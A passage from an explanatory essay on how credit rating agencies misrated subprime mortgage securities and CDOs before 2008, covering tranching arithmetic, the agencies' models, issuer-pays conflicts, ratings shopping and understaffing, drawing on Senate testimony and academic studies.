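Tranching also magnifies errors in p, the estimated default probability. If the analyst assumes 10% and the true figure is 20%, each loan is twice as risky as estimated, but at zero correlation the senior tranche of the two-loan pool is four times as risky, with a 4% chance of loss instead of 1%. With three loans and three tranches, the top tranche loses only if all three loans default, so the same error raises its risk eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%.

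### Making AAA securities from BBB tranches

A bank can repeat the operation on the tranches that are hard to sell. At zero correlation, the junior tranche in the example loses money 19% of the time. Suppose the bank combines it with an identical tranche from a separate pair of loans and sells a new senior tranche that loses money only if both junior tranches do. The chance of that is 19% × 19%, or 3.6%. The new security is safer than any of the four loans behind it, although the bank made it entirely from the riskier halves of two pools. The 3.6% figure assumes that the pools are unrelated. If the two junior tranches always lose money together, the new senior tranche has the same 19% risk as they do.

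To see how mortgage CDOs worked, suppose the BBB tranche of an RMBS bears losses between 4% and 8% of a $1 billion loan pool, which makes it a $40 million security. A CDO manager buys 25 such tranches from 25 pools, for $1 billion in all, and an agency rates the top 75% of the CDO as AAA. The manager has turned $1 billion of BBB securities into $750 million of AAA securities and $250 million of lower-rated ones. The AAA rating is reasonable if losses in one pool are largely unrelated to losses in the others. If losses reach 8% in five of the pools and stay under 4% in the other 20, the CDO loses 20% of its assets and the AAA holders lose nothing.

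But suppose house prices fall across the country and losses rise equally in all 25 pools. When losses reach 4%, the CDO is still untouched. At 5%, each BBB tranche has lost a quarter of its value and the CDO's cushion is gone. At 6%, the AAA holders have lost a third of their money, and at 8% they have lost all of it. A BBB tranche is so thin that a few extra points of loss on the loans can wipe it out, and in a national downturn this happens to all 25 at about the same time.

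CDOs that held other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the total by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006, according to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite. Banks issued $350 billion of them in 2006.

### How small errors grow

Coval and colleagues measured this sensitivity by simulating 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years (about right for a BB+ bond) and paid back half its value if it defaulted. The default correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. They divided each pool into a junior tranche that bore the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine tranche that bore losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche that bore the rest. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches into a second CDO (a CDO of CDOs) and divided it at the same points.

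They rated each tranche using Fitch's default rates, then changed one input at a time and rated it again. The table leaves out the ratings' plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Original inputs | Default probability 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC | BB | B |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A | BBB |
| CDO of CDOs, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | Below the scale | B | C |
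| CDO of CDOs, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA | AAA |

When the bonds' default probability rises from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds stay in the BB range, but the mezzanine tranche of the CDO of CDOs falls from AAA to BBB. At 10%, the mezzanine tranche loses half its expected payoff and no longer qualifies for any letter rating. The senior tranche is still AAA at 10% but falls to B at 12.5%, so its rating gives little warning of the decline.

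The senior tranche of an ordinary CDO is much less sensitive to the default probability. Doubling that probability lowers the tranche's rating to A but cuts its expected payoff by only 0.01%. Pooling and tranching can therefore make sound securities, but they are far less reliable when repeated on the weaker tranches. An RMBS is already a set of tranches cut from a loan pool, so a CDO of RMBS corresponds to the CDO of CDOs in the simulation.

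The inputs are modeled on common deals, not taken from mortgage market data, so the results can't show how large the agencies' own errors were. In one respect the inputs make the CDO of CDOs look too safe, because they never have the pools do badly together, as actual subprime pools did. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime RMBS fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. A CDO made from such securities had almost no chance of surviving.

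Coval and colleagues also argue that securities with the same rating carried different kinds of risk. In a large pool of mortgages, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, and the main risk left is a downturn that hurts most of them at once. A senior tranche therefore tends to fail in a severe recession, when its owner's other investments are failing too. A corporate bond can default even in a good year because of the company's own mistakes. Investors should want more interest for taking recession risk, and a bank exposed to it arguably needs more capital. The American capital rule of 2001 instead favoured AAA mortgage securities over AAA corporate bonds.

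### The CDO models

Moody's rated CDOs with a method called the binomial expansion technique. Its analysts modeled the pool as a smaller number of identical assets that defaulted independently of one another, and called that number the diversity score. A pool of 100 bonds with a score of 20 counted as 20 assets, each worth 5% of the pool. The analysts then calculated the chance of any number of defaults as they would the chance of that many heads in 20 tosses of a weighted coin. If each asset has a 10% chance of default, the chance that more than 30% of the pool defaults is about 0.24% with a score of 20, but 8.1% with a score of 5.

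The technique suited CDOs that mixed mortgages with credit card debt and aircraft leases. But by 2004 most CDOs consisted mainly of RMBS, according to Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's whose evidence appears in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Witt had become uncomfortable with how little correlation the method included. Rating new deals took up the working week, so he worked on a correction at night and on weekends. Moody's adopted part of it in June 2005. He told the Senate subcommittee that he had thought Moody's was putting far too little effort into getting the ratings right, though he had not thought they were wrong.

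S&P's model, the CDO Evaluator, simulated defaults using a Gaussian copula, as did Fitch's VECTOR and Moody's later CDOROM. For each asset, the computer draws a random number from a bell curve, and the numbers for different assets tend to be high or low together. An asset defaults if its number falls below a cutoff, which the analyst sets so that the asset defaults as often as its rating implies. The computer adds up the defaults, then repeats the process many times with new numbers. To be rated AAA, a tranche has to survive a level of defaults that the pool exceeds only very rarely in the simulations.

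The results depend heavily on each asset's default probability and on the correlation between the random numbers. For a mortgage CDO, the agencies took the default probabilities largely from their own ratings of the RMBS, so an error in those ratings carried over into the CDO's rating. They had little historical data on the correlation, so they used assumptions.

Richard Gugliada, the former head of S&P's CDO group, told the subcommittee that S&P had set the likelihood of correlated defaults at 30 out of 100 for corporate bonds and 40 out of 100 for RMBS. He said the crisis had shown that the RMBS figure should have been closer to 80 or 90. The subcommittee's paraphrase leaves it unclear whether these numbers are correlations between the defaults themselves or between the random numbers in the model. If they are default correlations, the senior tranche in the two-loan example has a 4.6% chance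 of loss at 0.4 and an 8.2% to 9.1% chance at 0.8 to 0.9. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, so at the higher correlations the senior holder has hardly any protection.

Gugliada gave this estimate after RMBS from across the country had failed together. It is good evidence of how wrong the assumption was, but weaker evidence of what a careful analyst would have chosen in 2005.

S&P did know about some more obvious faults. In March 2006 a manager at the investment firm Aladdin Capital pointed out that the new version of the Evaluator assumed a 5% correlation between two companies in the same region if they were in different local industries, but zero if they were in the same one. S&P's staff had already noticed this and decided to wait until the next update to fix it. Programming errors also affected a few products, notably constant proportion debt obligations, but the mortgage ratings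 failed mainly because of the assumptions and data behind them.

### Loan histories and unverified files

When house prices are rising, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house or take out a new loan against its higher value, so even weak loans produce few losses. The agencies' data on subprime loans came mostly from the mid-1990s onwards, when prices were rising, and included few examples of the riskiest loans of 2004 to 2007, such as loans for more than the house was worth. A former Moody's managing director compared relying on this data to "observing 100 years of weather in Antarctica to forecast the weather in Hawaii".

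More data from the same years did not always help. In 2002 S&P bought records of about 640,000 loans and used them to derive an equation, which predicted that adjustable-rate loans would default less often than fixed-rate ones. Its staff found this implausible and left the equation out of the model. They were probably right, but they could not have learned from those records how adjustable-rate borrowers would cope with falling house prices.

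Raiter believes S&P could still have learned much more. His group collected records of about 2.8 million loans, and by early 2004 a preliminary analysis suggested that the model in use understated the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans (Alt-A borrowers had fair credit but often did not document their income). S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005. Raiter says that for three years in a row management refused his requests for money to develop a version using the full data set, and that as far as he knows S&P never used one.

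S&P told the subcommittee that the loan data it bought between 2002 and 2006 gave no meaningful results it could use before 2006. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Raiter had lost the budget argument and S&P faced public blame for its ratings. But S&P's adjustment in 2005 suggests that it accepted at least part of what Raiter's group had found.

Moody's generally bought no new loan data for its model from 2002 to 2006. Until December 2006, it rated subprime pools by comparing them with pools it had already rated, so any past leniency carried over to new deals. Its new model, M3 Subprime, tested each pool against 1,250 economic scenarios. Interviewers for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) spoke to Roger Stein, who had led the team that built the model, and found that Moody's had adjusted it until its predicted losses matched the views of the company's mortgage analysts.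 The model could therefore hardly serve as an independent check on those views.

S&P also did not check that the banks' files were accurate. It relied instead on the issuers' promise to buy back any loan with incorrect data. LEVELS rejected loans with inconsistent entries, but a false income that looked plausible would pass. Raiter recalls that S&P discouraged its staff from using the term "due diligence" because it might expose the company to liability.

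The value of such a promise depends on the company's ability to pay. The companies making these promises included Countrywide, Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, all heavily exposed to mortgages. They were most likely to run short of money when many loans went bad, which was when investors would want them to honour the promise. Raiter's group asked S&P's corporate analysts to help it score these companies' ability to pay, but the corporate group had no staff to spare.

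### New models and old ratings

By July 2006 S&P had concluded that its investment-grade subprime RMBS needed 40% more protection against losses. For example, a AAA tranche that had needed a 20% cushion under the old model would now need 28%, so a $1 billion pool would support $720 million of AAA securities instead of $800 million. Moody's had raised its requirements by about 30% since 2003. In 2006 and the first half of 2007, neither agency ran the subprime RMBS it had already rated through its revised model, although many of those securities contained the same kinds of loans.

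Both agencies told the subcommittee that a pool's payment record predicted its future better than a statistical model did. That argument has some force for an old pool, since years of payments reveal things about the borrowers that the original file did not. But many of these loans were less than a year old, and some borrowers were still paying a low introductory interest rate. Their payments so far could not show what they would do once the rate rose and they could no longer refinance.

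In an internal email in October 2005, an S&P manager gave other reasons for not re-rating old bonds: a shortage of staff, a lack of suitable models in the surveillance department (which monitored existing ratings), and concern that a mass change of ratings could disrupt the market. Several S&P managers and analysts told the subcommittee that resources and disruption were the real reasons. Raiter says upper management resisted re-rating old bonds because it would make ratings more volatile and might cost the company revenue. The CDO group took more than a year to start using a major revision of the Evaluator while it debated what to do with existing deals.

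A AAA security from early 2006 might have met a looser test than one from late 2006, and investors could not tell from the rating which test S&P had applied. Capital rules and investment mandates treated both the same. The delay also allowed errors to build up. According to a July 2007 email from a senior S&P executive, the agency's surveillance staff could generally downgrade a security only after its loans had produced actual losses, and preferred to lower it by no more than three notches at a time.

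### What the agencies could have known

In October 2008 S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was happening, whether homeowners, regulators, investors or the rating agencies. But in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, Moody's chief executive told the Senate that his agency had published warnings about subprime loans for years and had steadily raised the protection it required between 2003 and 2006.

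Both defences have some truth. In a 2004 report, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, called a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely but warned that losses on high-risk mortgages could climb if prices fell or interest rates rose. The FBI warned publicly about mortgage fraud that year. In September 2005 S&P itself published a report on the housing market called *Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?* A year later, one S&P employee wrote to another that the head of mortgage surveillance was seeing losses of up to 50% on individual loans.

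The agencies therefore knew that the loans were getting worse, even if they didn't expect house prices to fall across the country. That alone justified requiring thicker cushions against losses, but the agencies raised their requirements too late and by too little.

A cautious analyst could doubt the ratings without predicting a national fall in house prices. Suppose such a fall would cost the holders of a Aaa CDO tranche 10% of their money. To keep the expected loss under 0.0016%, the chance of a fall within five years would have to be less than 0.016%, or about 1 in 6,250, even if nothing else could cause a loss. In 2005 an analyst could think a fall unlikely, as many sensible people did, and still see no basis for odds that low. An S&P executive told Congress in 2007 that some of the company's data went back to the Great Depression, when house prices had fallen across much of the country.

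This criticism applies most strongly to CDOs of RMBS, where a modest fall could wipe out the AAA tranche. A senior tranche cut directly from a loan pool had a much larger margin for error. It is also harder to say what the right rating would have been. Raiter thinks the better S&P model would have made deals backed by the weakest loans unprofitable, and that lenders might have stopped making those loans. He may be right about deals that needed an S&P rating, but a bank could go to another agency.

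### Why a second rating added little protection

Most of these securities had ratings from two or three agencies. The Comptroller's ruling of 1936 and the SEC's rule of 1975 both treated a second rating as a safeguard, which it is if the agencies make different mistakes.

The formula from the two-loan example also shows how much a second rating helps. Suppose each of two agencies wrongly gives AAA to 10% of the securities it examines. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about only 1% of the securities. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, both are wrong about 9.1%, so the second agency catches fewer than one in ten of the first agency's errors.

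The agencies' errors on mortgage securities were closely related because the agencies took their loan information from the same bank and used loan histories that covered many of the same years of rising prices. Their CDO software also came from the same family of models, whose assumptions set the correlation between mortgage pools too low. Griffin and Tang built a simple copula simulation and ran it with one agency's average inputs for each CDO. The AAA shares it produced had a correlation of 0.82 with those from the agency's own model, so anyone who used the standard method with similar inputs was likely to reach a similar answer.

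The three agencies did not all measure risk the same way, and the cushions they required for a given deal could differ noticeably. A second rating could therefore reveal careless analysis or an unusually generous agency, but it offered little protection against a national fall in house prices, because all three had assumed that mortgage pools in different parts of the country would seldom fail together.

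## 2000 to 2007: who paid for the ratings, and what that did to them

The banks that needed AAA ratings for their mortgage deals paid the agencies for them. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the seller of a security buys the rating and investors read it for free. The agencies had worked this way for about thirty years when the mortgage boom began, including for ordinary company bonds. The boom made the agencies more dependent on individual banks, because a small number of them now supplied a large part of the agencies' income and could take each deal to a competitor.

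### From subscribers to issuers

Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970, after six decades of selling its ratings to investors, and S&P followed in July 1974. Historians haven't settled why, but White lists several explanations. Cheap photocopying let subscribers share rating manuals, which made the manuals harder to sell. The Penn Central bankruptcy of 1970 frightened bond investors, so companies became more willing to pay for an outsider's approval. The agencies may also have realised that issuers would pay for ratings because they needed them to reach banks and other regulated buyers. Finally, a business that serves two groups, as a newspaper serves readers and advertisers, can charge either, and minor circumstances may decide which.

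Moody's made its decision before the SEC created the NRSRO category in 1975, so the category can't explain it, although banks had been subject to the Comptroller's rule since 1936. S&P made its change eight months after the SEC proposed to write ratings into its capital rule, so regulation is a more plausible motive for S&P.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it began charging issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this change to measure how the payer affected ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage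 points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Because Moody's ratings serve as the benchmark, a recession or any other event that affected both agencies can't explain the result. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest. The journal version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), identifies these as bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

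A more favorable explanation is that issuers who pay an agency also tell it more. Bonsall (2014) studied the same two switches and found that when the agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic about a company, the company tended to earn more in later years. Some of the higher ratings therefore seem to have reflected better information. Better information does not easily explain why ratings rose only on certain bonds, unless the issuers of those bonds also had the most to reveal, which is possible for weaker companies. Both explanations may be partly right. In either case the change was modest, and nothing in the record of corporate ratings from the 1970s resembles what happened to mortgage ratings thirty years later.

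### The money in mortgage ratings

The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities, according to the chair of the Senate subcommittee that investigated them (*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, 2010). Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 residential mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007. Revenue at Raiter's residential mortgage group at S&P grew tenfold between 1995 and 2005.

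An agency's fee was at most $135,000 for an RMBS and $750,000 for a CDO, while an investment bank earned between $5 million and $10 million on each CDO, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011). The rating fee was therefore a minor expense for the bank, which cared far more about the size of the AAA tranche and the closing date.

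The agency could lose the fee late in the process. Raiter explains that S&P told the banker how much protection each tranche would need, and the banker gave S&P the job if he accepted the answer. Griffin and Tang report that a bank that could not agree with an agency on a CDO could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another. An agency stood to lose more business when an investment bank switched than when an ordinary company did, because the bank brought deals month after month, while the company might issue bonds only every few years. In a 2001 performance review, Moody's told one lawyer to think of a deal as "one piece of a larger relationship".

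This money could distort ratings without anyone taking a bribe. A bank could collect several honest ratings and publish only the highest. An agency could loosen its standards to keep a customer, or spend too little of its fees on the staff and data that accurate ratings required. These problems call for different remedies. Stricter ethics rules for analysts, for instance, would not stop a bank from choosing the highest of several honest ratings.

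### Shopping among honest opinions

Suppose three agencies assess the same bond. Each is right on average, but its rating contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two-thirds of its ratings fall within a notch of the truth. The issuer sees all three opinions and publishes only the highest. If the errors follow a bell curve, the published rating is too high by an average of:

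3 ÷ (2√π) × 1 notch ≈ 0.85 notch

The bias here comes entirely from the issuer's choice of opinion, even though no agency has lied or shaded its rating, and it grows with the number of opinions the issuer can choose from. The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one opinion rates a bond investment grade when its true quality is one notch below.

| Opinions sought | Average error in the best one | Chance that the bond reaches investment grade |
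|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 notch | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 notch | 40% |

An issuer gets the full benefit of shopping when a rule asks for a rating from "at least one" NRSRO. If the rule requires two ratings, the issuer publishes the highest two of three, and their average is still 0.42 notch too high. If the rule also counts only the lower of those two, it uses the middle of the three ratings, which is right on average. This small change in wording can remove the bias, as long as the issuer has only three agencies to choose from.

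Rejected opinions stay private, so an investor can't tell a bond that earned an A from its only agency from one that earned it from the most generous of three. If she knew that the issuer had consulted three agencies, she could subtract 0.85 notch. Investors in company bonds seem to make rough allowances for doubtful ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with an agency had higher ratings but no lower default rates, and that investors paid less for their bonds. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher yields where the agencies paid by issuers gave more favourable ratings than one paid by investors. (James has worked as a paid expert for S&P.) Capital requirements can't make such allowances, because they depend on the published rating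 even if everyone in the market discounts it.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp model this kind of selection in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, agencies report honestly, but investors fail to allow for the opinions they don't see. The more complex a security is, the more the agencies' opinions differ and the more the issuer gains by shopping. In the example above, the inflation is proportional to the size of the errors, so it falls to 0.42 notch if their standard deviation is half a notch and rises to 1.7 notches if it is two. The theory therefore predicts more inflation on CDOs than on company bonds, even if the agencies are equally honest about both.

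*Statement of Gary Witt* (2010) gives a clear example of ratings shopping in the commercial mortgage market. Early in the financial crisis, Moody's expected conditions there to worsen and raised its standards. Witt, who ran part of Moody's CDO business until 2005, recalls that its share of the ratings fell from 75% to 25%. Even during the crisis, issuers went to the agencies that gave higher ratings, and Witt concluded that no agency could solve the problem alone.

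Witt also describes a case in which an agency gained business by not updating an assumption. Short-term interest rates rose from about 1% at the start of 2004 to 4.5% by the end of 2005. He understood from press reports and people in the market that S&P did not update the interest rates in its mortgage model until mid-2005. Its ratings of the middle tranches of RMBS were therefore higher than Moody's, and Moody's lost much of that business until S&P made the change. S&P may simply have been slow, but the banks still rewarded it with business.

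However, shopping among honest opinions can't explain the scale of the downgrades that followed. By April 2010 the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA subprime RMBS issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007. Even the highest junk rating, BB+, is ten notches below AAA. Part of that fall reflects a housing collapse that a sound rating need not have assumed, but shopping inflates ratings by an average of only 0.85 notch in the example. It adds less if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, as they did on mortgages. At a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the average inflation drops to 0.27 notch. Shopping probably did more damage indirectly, by threatening the revenue of any agency that was stricter than its competitors.

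### Loosening standards to keep customers

An agency that inflates a rating gains a fee now and risks its reputation later. Put crudely, inflation pays if:

fee from the deal > chance of exposure × future profit lost

Suppose an agency earns $750,000 for rating a CDO, and a scandal would cost it $500 million in future profits. If one generous rating has a 1 in 500 chance of causing that scandal, the expected cost is $1 million, so the agency does better to be honest. But few securities default in a boom, and a bad rating may go unnoticed for years. If the chance falls to 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $500,000 and the agency gains by inflating the rating.

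Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro develop this argument in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, some investors take ratings at face value and others check them. An agency is most tempted to inflate ratings when many investors are trusting and the risk to its reputation is small, and both conditions are more likely in a boom. Adding agencies doesn't necessarily discipline them the way competition disciplines sellers in an ordinary market, because the customer who can go elsewhere is the issuer, who wants a high rating.

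Rules that refer to ratings weaken the incentive further. If issuers still had to buy ratings for regulatory purposes after a scandal, and the agency therefore kept half its future profits, the expected cost in the example would drop to $250,000. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013), by Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris, models investors who know when a rating carries little information but still pay more for a highly rated security because it reduces their capital requirement. If this advantage is large enough, the agency in the model stops spending money on careful analysis and sells the high rating for its regulatory value. Smaller advantages can make ratings either more or less informative, but they always increase the number of highly rated securities.

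Under the 2001 US capital rule, a AAA rating instead of BBB could save a bank about $640,000 a year on every $100 million of mortgage-security tranches. For $750 million of AAA securities from a CDO, the saving would be $4.8 million a year, while the rating fee was charged once and was at most $750,000. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* concluded in its formal findings that legal requirements to hold highly rated assets had put pressure on the agencies to inflate ratings.

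If regulation creates the demand for high ratings, changing who pays may not remove the problem. An insurer that wants the higher interest on a risky bond without the capital requirement also has a reason to prefer a generous agency. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a small agency whose subscribers are investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. The paper is an unpublished draft about one firm, and its result is in some tension with the finding that Egan-Jones's ratings became no less informative once it was an NRSRO. But it is evidence against the idea that investor-paid ratings would be neutral.

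Fitch's growth made the threat to the two larger agencies more credible. Richard Michalek, a lawyer in Moody's CDO group from 1999 to 2007, explains how this worked for CDOs in *Statement of Richard Michalek* (2010). Many buyers required two ratings, and at first that nearly always meant Moody's and S&P, so a bank couldn't drop either. As investors came to accept Fitch, any two of the three would do, and a bank could threaten to leave out whichever was strictest. He recalls that Goldman Sachs was especially quick to tell Moody's when "S&P doesn't require that".

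In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P issued higher corporate ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. Fitch did not grow at random, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the comparison between Moody's and S&P in the 1970s. The result still supports Bolton and his co-authors against the common assumption that the industry's main fault was too little competition.

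The most detailed evidence on mortgage-era products comes from Griffin and Tang, who obtained one agency's records for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, they compared the AAA share implied by the agency's model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84% of deals, and the average difference across all deals was 12.1 percentage points. On a $1 billion CDO, that is an extra $121 million of AAA securities.

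Analysts are entitled to overrule a model, and a good analyst may know about strengths in a deal that the software ignores. But the manager's experience, insurance and other protections did not explain the adjustments. The best predictor was how small an AAA tranche the model had allowed:

| Group of CDOs, by the AAA share in the model | AAA share in the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
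| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | 85.3% | About zero | 85.3% |

Deals with larger adjustments suffered more downgrades by July 2009. An honest analyst who distrusts extreme results might also pull them towards the average, but then the adjustments should have improved the ratings, or at least done no harm.

Griffin and Tang also found that more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. This shortfall added another 2.7 points to the average AAA share. From about that month, most new deals met the AAA standard exactly. They estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its published standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average. They worked from a single agency's records, which don't show why anyone approved an adjustment. But a fault in the model can't explain why the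 agency so often departed from it in the same direction.

In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010), Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery studied subprime and Alt-A mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007. The riskier a deal's loans, the smaller the share of it that was highly rated, so the ratings did contain information. But after adjusting for the risk of the loans, the researchers found that rating standards slipped between early 2005 and mid-2007. Deals with many poorly documented loans also did worse than others with the same initial ratings. Standards fell around the peak of the market, when the agencies had the most business to lose, but optimism about house prices was also most widespread then.

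A few internal messages are more direct evidence of motive. An S&P analyst complained that a new version of the mortgage model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Levin describes another exchange, in which a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to pay Moody's a higher fee on the assumption that the agency would work towards "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis did not depend on the fee. The S&P message is strong evidence about one model, but the Merrill Lynch exchange shows what the banker hoped for and doesn't establish that he got it.

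### How the pressure reached analysts

Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, had owned Moody's for decades before making it a separate public company in 2000. Senior managers could then receive stock options in Moody's itself. Mark Froeba, a lawyer in Moody's CDO group from 1997 to 2007, dates the change in the company's culture from that point. According to *Testimony of Mark Froeba* (Froeba, 2010), analysts most feared contributing to a wrong rating when he arrived, but by the time he left they most feared losing market share or upsetting a client. He recalls no explicit order to put market share ahead of accuracy, but says analysts learned that managers would not support them if their work put a deal at risk.

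Michalek says that Brian Clarkson, the new head of structured finance, visited the investment banks that brought Moody's the most business, then called the group's lawyers to his office one at a time. Clarkson told Michalek that the banks found him difficult because he made too many comments on their documents, and asked him why he shouldn't be fired. Michalek received a smaller bonus that year. He began to make fewer comments, and he thinks his colleagues noticed.

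Moody's lawyer had to check that a CDO's documents, which could run to hundreds of pages, described the same deal as the model. One standard clause let investors remove the manager who chose the CDO's assets. Moody's lawyers generally wanted negligence to be enough for removal, but many banks insisted on gross negligence, which is much harder to prove. The banks often won by pointing to a recent deal that Moody's had already approved on the weaker terms.

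Many of those approvals came from a colleague Michalek calls Lawyer X, who skipped large parts of the documents. Banks began to request Lawyer X by name. They also asked Moody's to keep Michalek off their deals. He lists Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers and UBS among the banks that did so or appeared to. Banks could therefore seek out a lenient reviewer within a single agency. Each lenient approval also became a template for later deals, including ones a stricter lawyer reviewed.

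In late 2002 or early 2003 Michalek compared the ratings on his deals with the ratings on Lawyer X's deals, and found that Lawyer X's had held up markedly worse. He doesn't claim this proves the value of careful review. The difference might have been luck, or the banks with the most aggressive deals might have sought out Lawyer X.

Witt, the manager, confirms part of this account. In late 2004 or early 2005, a Goldman Sachs banker asked him to keep Michalek off the bank's CDOs for a year and said he would otherwise call one of Witt's superiors. Witt thought Michalek was an exceptionally thorough analyst and feared that a complaint would cost Michalek his job. After discussing the request with Michalek, Witt agreed to it so that he could at least keep consulting him informally.

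Witt's overall account is milder, though. He understood that he was to get the ratings right first and make money second. He could lose business as long as he could explain why Moody's was right and its competitors were wrong. Eric Kolchinsky, who once ran the Moody's unit that rated subprime CDOs, described a similar practice more critically to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. International Business Times reported that he too said there had been no directive to lower standards, but that managers had to explain and defend every deal they missed. The two accounts are compatible, because a manager who has to justify each lost deal, and hears nothing about deals won on weak terms, will tend to relax her standards even if her superiors want accurate ratings.

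These witnesses had left Moody's, some of them unwillingly, and Froeba was working for a firm that consulted on CDOs. Clarkson did not give his side at the same hearing because of a medical emergency, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credibility of Credit Ratings, the Investment Decisions Made Based on those Ratings*. But Witt confirmed what Michalek had told the Senate about the Goldman request, even though the story reflected badly on him. Michalek had not named the manager who received the request, and Witt identified himself as that manager.

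Raiter, by contrast, testified that market share was not a problem for his group at S&P, which rated between 92% and 96% of the market by 2004. He blamed senior managers who wanted higher profits and refused to pay for better analysis.

### Too few people for the work

In 1999 Moody's CDO group had seven lawyers and rated between 40 and 60 deals a year, or about six to nine per lawyer. In 2006 it had roughly 12 lawyers and rated more than 600 deals, or about 50 per lawyer. Later deals often copied earlier ones, so they needed less review, but probably not as little as a sixth as much. According to Michalek, the group had assigned both a lawyer and a quantitative analyst to every deal, but by his last two years it was increasingly assigning only one person per deal.

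Raiter's group at S&P issued five or six times as many mortgage ratings in 2005 as in 1995, without a similar increase in staff. Several managers asked S&P's chief criteria officer for structured finance how many ratings an analyst could handle in a month without a loss of quality. They hoped the number would force the company to hire, but they never got an answer.

Witt had trouble keeping experienced staff because investment banks hired them away with higher pay. He once tried to recruit a quantitative analyst he knew was very good, but his boss refused to add $20,000 to the offer, less than 3% of the largest fee for a single CDO. Witt calls this poor management in a business with such high margins.

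The shortage also affected old ratings. While Moody's was preparing its method for mixed CDOs in 2000 and 2001, the head of its mortgage group told Michalek that analysts were not reviewing many RMBS tranches as often as they would have liked. Michalek says some ratings might have gone more than a year, or even more than two, without a review. The CDO group kept using Moody's mortgage ratings as inputs without question, although it marked down ratings that came only from a competitor.

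Underinvestment is harder to detect than a deliberately inflated rating. An analyst who handles 50 deals a year may report exactly what she believes after the limited time she has for each. Her errors are honest, but the agency made them more likely by spending too little on the work. It was easier to underspend because banks did not pay more for accuracy, and a better model could lose the agency business if it showed that deals needed thicker cushions against losses.

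### How much honest error explains

Witt partly agrees with the agencies' defence that almost nobody saw the size of the housing bubble before 2007. When Moody's revised its correlation assumptions in June 2005, the extra interest that investors demanded on AAA mortgage CDOs had been falling for two years, so investors seemed to see less risk. He thinks Moody's would have found it hard to justify much higher correlations from the data it had. Weill, who ran the team that monitored Moody's mortgage securities, likewise says in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010) that Moody's still believed in early 2007 that these securities had enough protection.

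Some of the banks' losses support this view. According to the Senate subcommittee, Deutsche Bank lost $4.5 billion in the mortgage market, and a bank that had known the ratings were too high would presumably have held fewer mortgage securities. S&P's president also told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that the company had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct, in that a search of more than two million emails had produced only a few embarrassing ones.

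Widespread optimism does not fully excuse a company whose job is to check other people's optimism. In late 2007, Moody's chief executive told his staff that in 2004 and 2005 Fitch and S&P "went nuts" and everything was investment grade. He had an interest in blaming his competitors, but the remark suggests that he knew of looser standards elsewhere and saw them as a competitive problem.

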